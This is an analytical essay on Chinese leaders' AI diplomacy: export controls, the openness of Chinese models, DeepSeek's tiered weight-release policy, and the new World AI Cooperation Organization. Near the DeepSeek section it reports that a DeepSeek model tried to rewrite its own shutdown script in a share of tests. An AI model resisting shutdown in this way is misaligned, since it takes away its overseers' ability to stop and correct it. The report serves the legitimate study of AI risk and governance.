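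BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on AI safety, but gave no details of the guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI. Both governments now favour human control, but Xi was talking about AI in general and Bessent about armed force.

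### Do such statements matter?

A sceptic would say that these phrases are easy to endorse, because hardly any government would argue against human control and nobody can show that a country has crossed an undefined line. Even specific promises may change little. The Global Call's organisers note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for mass surveillance. China was one of them, and it still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. Sheehan and Singer judged that China gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that its talk of safety had been "predominantly symbolic". But they thought the technical detail in Framework 2.0 might be starting to change that.

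The best reply is that public statements at this level give other people permission to act. A Chinese official who wants to spend money on testing AI for loss of control can make the case much more easily if the country's leaders have already named the problem. For example, China's internet regulator said that the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to apply the framework, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Talks between leaders can have a similar effect. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the start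 of institution-building was among the May summit's more profound achievements.

This is decent evidence that vague statements can lead to rules, but it concerns Xi's statements, not Li's. The Beijing scientists' list came soon after Davos, but their dialogues had begun in October 2023, before Li said anything about a red line. The Global Call's organisers have made the clearest use of his remark, naming him among the leaders who support "binding international guardrails on AI". That overstates his position, since Li never said that the line should be a matter of international law.

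## What kind of openness was he asking for, and does practice match it?

Li asked for three kinds of openness: an end to restrictions on technology trade, the sharing of AI models and know-how (especially with developing countries), and governance that includes every country. China's practice matches his words best on sharing, because its companies give away some of the world's strongest models. But its government restricts technology exports too, and its new organisation for AI governance has mostly attracted developing countries.

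Li's WEF speeches combine several requests that he made separately at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, nine days after his Dalian speech. According to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he wanted countries to allow "free trade in equipment" and the flow of data across borders. He wanted cheap AI services for small businesses and the public, and help for developing countries with networks, computing power and data. He also wanted "an international mechanism with universal participation" to govern AI.

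### Trade: the small yard and China's own fence

The restrictions Li has in mind date mainly from October 2022. That month the US government imposed export controls on the most powerful chips for training language models and on chipmaking equipment, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. American officials argued that such chips would help China's armed forces design weapons and plan operations, and help its police with surveillance.

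US officials called this approach "small yard, high fence", a phrase Li criticised in Dalian in 2024. The idea is older than the chip rules. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, argued in 2010 for higher walls around fewer items, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later used the phrase to defend the policy. Critics reply that the range of restricted items keeps growing, and Washington did widen the rules in 2023 and 2024.

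Li argues that barriers also hurt the countries that put them up. In Dalian in 2026, he said that a connected global market makes innovation cheaper and that "no country or company can succeed alone". His argument has some support, since the American chip company Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion in 2025 after Washington restricted sales of a chip designed for the Chinese market. But Li also said in Dalian that Chinese companies had faced "unfair external suppression" and that their perseverance had "finally paid off". If so, the controls helped China build its own industry, which is a good reason for the United States to oppose them but a weaker one for China.

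He had sounded less confident a year earlier. In Shanghai in July 2025, he warned of a shortage of AI chips (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). That suggests the controls were at least keeping chips scarce.

Washington has since loosened its chip export controls somewhat. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case, but it kept its stricter policy for more advanced chips. Chinese developers were still short of chips in August 2026, when Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they struggled to serve users and train new models at the same time.

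China also restricts exports. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October it announced much wider rules, which covered even some foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it suspended the wider rules for a year but kept the April licences.

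In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce then proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It asked for comments until 15 November but told companies to start registering the affected exports at once. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, according to Xinhua, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would require licences for other exports, including AI that helps to find security flaws in software.

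The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the list was precise and limited, that most AI technology could still leave China freely, and that the controls targeted no particular country. Apart from the last point, this closely resembles the American case for a "small yard". Three months earlier, in the Shanghai speech that Xinhua published in full, Xi had objected to "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI".

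Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, defended the draft in Global Times by noting that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others all control technology exports. That is true, and a ban on exporting malicious-code generators is easy to justify. But Li had asked for removing the barriers, not for better-aimed controls. On trade, his government now seems to object mainly to what other countries choose to control.

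### Sharing: how open is Chinese AI?

Li said in Tianjin in 2025 that China's innovation was "open and open-source". The official English text of his Dalian speech a year later has the more careful wording "Much of its innovation is open-source".

Even the careful version is generous if "open-source" is used strictly. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, reserves the term for models whose developers release the code and training data as well as the weights. Most of the "open" models it discusses come with only the weights. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, similarly told the German broadcaster DW that Chinese models are quite open in weight but slightly less open in source. This matters little to most users, because DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 all carry the MIT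 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell products built on it. It matters more to scientists who want to know what data a model was trained on.

Independent evidence supports Li's claim that the models are popular but does not confirm his figure of 10 billion downloads. In 2025 researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, put Chinese developers' share of recent downloads at about 17 percent, slightly above the American share. Webster describes Alibaba's Qwen models as widely adopted and used in working software around the world. Many American businesses have come to depend on cheap Chinese AI, according to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*.

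Chinese companies were also still releasing their strongest models openly in 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 during the World AI Conference in July and said its 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the world's largest open-source model, as Ng and Chan reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, whose weights were public by October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Some Chinese models are closed, including Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model in 2025. But Webster notes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, so Li's comparison with other countries is fair on this point.

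A free model can still be expensive for a poor country to use. According to Webster, the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a government that cannot afford it will end up paying someone else to run the model. Li's 2024 suggestions did cover computing power, but the largest specific promise since then was Xi's July 2026 offer of 5,000 places on AI training programmes for developing countries over five years, which is fewer than 40 places each if divided among about 130 countries.

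Chinese companies also have self-interested reasons to release their models openly. Webster argues that open release brings start-ups attention, investors and recruits, and it may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. It also lets others supply the chips needed to run the models, so the American chip controls may have encouraged the openness that Li now advertises. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that openness gives Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also reports doubts that the openness can last, because larger models cost more to train and companies will want to charge for them.

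*China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and others limits on foreign access to both closed and open models. Under one proposal, described by the financial news site Forkast, developers of basic open tools would only have to file a form, more advanced technology would face a security review, and China might keep the most sensitive models within the country.

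The October draft was much milder. The ministry would not control technology that companies had already made public, and it promised almost automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology on the restricted list, according to Xinhua. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or website, but a company would need a licence to install one on a customer's servers abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So the state now has a control that it could tighten later, but it is letting companies release and license their models.

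### The distillation dispute

American critics object that China had no right to share some of what it shares. By July 2026, US politicians and several large American AI companies, including Anthropic, had accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation. In distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which is far cheaper than working out how to produce them. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

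Beijing calls the accusation "groundless", according to Ng and Chan. Even if it is true, the finished models are just as open to the people who download them. But it would weaken Li's claim in Dalian that "no one can copy their way to an innovation edge".

### Can open weights respect a red line?

Open release is hard to reconcile with a red line, because nobody can recall model weights once they are released. A company that runs its own model can filter requests, ban a user or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computer.

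Supporters of open release have good arguments too. Outsiders can inspect an open model, and network defenders can run it without sending secrets to another company. Open models also spread AI's benefits beyond a small group, which Li called for at Davos. Releasing a model weaker than one already available to everyone adds little danger, although this argument depends on the earlier release having been safe.

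Chinese institutions have both encouraged open-source AI and urged caution about it. In December 2023 a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, listed caution about open-sourcing among notable ways to govern AI, according to AI Safety in China. In July 2026 Xi asked countries to "encourage open source" and, in the next of his four points, to keep AI "always under human control". Webster takes this as a sign that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. He infers that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped the releases.

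Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds about openness, because the state already watches the Chinese internet so closely. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open models became good enough at hacking to threaten China itself. The export draft fits this view, since the commerce ministry's stated worries include attacks on infrastructure and on defence systems.

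DeepSeek gave the most detailed Chinese answer on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy on which weights it will release (described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the company's safety filters and 12 percent with them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters.

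Under the new policy, DeepSeek will test every model without its filters before releasing the weights. The tests will cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication. DeepSeek will then place the model in a tier by comparing it with other companies' models on each danger.

| Tier | How dangerous the model is | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
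|---|---|---|
| L1 | Less than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least as much as the strongest open model, but less than the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as much as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, and approval by its ethics committee |

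For its red-line analysis, DeepSeek refers to the newer version of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. This is a real attempt to combine open weights with red lines, since a model that fails stays on DeepSeek's own servers. But the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed scores, its own committee decides, and it does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models.

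The tiers also have a flaw, because the limit for L1 rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous open model, and DeepSeek can then release more dangerous models under standard procedures. One careless company could in effect raise the limit for DeepSeek and any other company that copied its policy. Only a rule that binds every developer would prevent this, which is presumably why Li wanted everyone to observe the red line.

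### Governance: the World AI Cooperation Organization

Li made his main proposal for such common rules in Shanghai in July 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that he said AI must remain a tool that humans control and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. He was more specific about risks than in any of his WEF speeches. He mentioned machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, and called global governance fragmented, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Sobhan reports that he warned of AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

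A year later, on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time and called the new body a response to "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries. He said AI development should be a symphony and not "a solo performance by a single country".

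SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO has three priorities: training people and widening access to AI, matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and supporting the work of the United Nations. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Safety is among the agreement's aims, but none of the three priorities involves testing models or setting limits on them. WAICO therefore looks more like a way to share technology than to enforce a red line.

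The organisation is also still being set up. By 9 November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, but a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua was still talking about getting it into operation.

SESEC's list of the first 37 members includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan, Iran and Vietnam. Apart from Russia, the European members are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The United States, Japan, India and all the EU countries are not on the list, although any state may join. A Chinese research centre estimated that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but China accounts for a large part of that.

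Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The United States, by contrast, had argued at a UN meeting the week before the signing that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It also leads Pax Silica, a group that works on AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain, Australia and India. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng and Chan interviewed, saw WAICO as China's answer to that group.

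Others were cautious. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer thought WAICO's offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at technology governance, but wanted a broader range of countries to sign up. Nine more have joined since the signing. SESEC names eight of them, again mostly from Asia and Africa, so they are unlikely to satisfy her. SESEC also asks whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards, since most of them have little AI technology of their own.

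China's commerce ministry promised easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members when it explained its draft export controls, according to Xinhua. That should help poorer members and give other countries a reason to join. But it would also make access to some Chinese technology depend partly on belonging to a Chinese-led group, which is hard to reconcile with the "nondiscriminatory environment" Li asked for at Davos.
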